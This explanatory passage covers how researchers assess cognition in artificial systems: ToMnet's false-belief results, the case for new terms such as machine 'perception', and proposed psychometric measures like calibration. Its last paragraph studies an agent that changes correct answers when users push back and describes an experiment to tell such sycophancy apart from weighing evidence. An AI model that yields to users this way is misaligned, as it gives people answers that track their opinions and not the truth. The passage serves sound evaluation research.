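Shevlin and Halina's main example is ToMnet, a network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018. It learned to predict how simple agents would move around a grid, and it passed a test in which one of the agents had a false belief. Shevlin and Halina say that psychologists would describe this as reading behaviour rather than minds. They think ToMnet is valuable because it shows that a system can pass such a test by reading behaviour alone. Psychologists had suspected this but could not demonstrate it with animals whose full history they didn't know. However, although ToMnet was trained only on behaviour, it might have learned to represent something like a belief, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out.

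Shevlin and Halina point out that scientists don't agree on what mechanism underlies theory of mind in adult humans, so they have no definite pattern to look for in a network. Shevlin and Halina also suggest that new terms may be needed for some artificial systems. Machine vision, for example, makes errors that no person would make and detects things that people miss, so calling it "perception" may be more misleading than helpful.

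In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a set of measures for artificial agents. They want to avoid both dismissing an agent because it isn't biological and crediting it with a human-like inner life because it writes fluently. Researchers would profile each agent's tendencies in a particular field of use and update the profile as the agent changed. One measure is calibration, or how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated agent says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 will be right. Other measures include how easily users can sway the agent and whether it keeps track of where its information came from.

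New measures would remove the assumption that an agent's abilities divide up the way an animal's do. Some proposed measures still come from human psychology, and all need controls. For example, an agent that changes its answer when a user disagrees may be too easily influenced, or it may be treating the user's opinion as evidence. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by having users challenge right and wrong answers equally often, and telling the agent in advance how reliable each user is. An agent that weighs evidence should give way more often to a reliable user than to an unreliable one, while an agent that simply tends to agree should give way to both about equally often.
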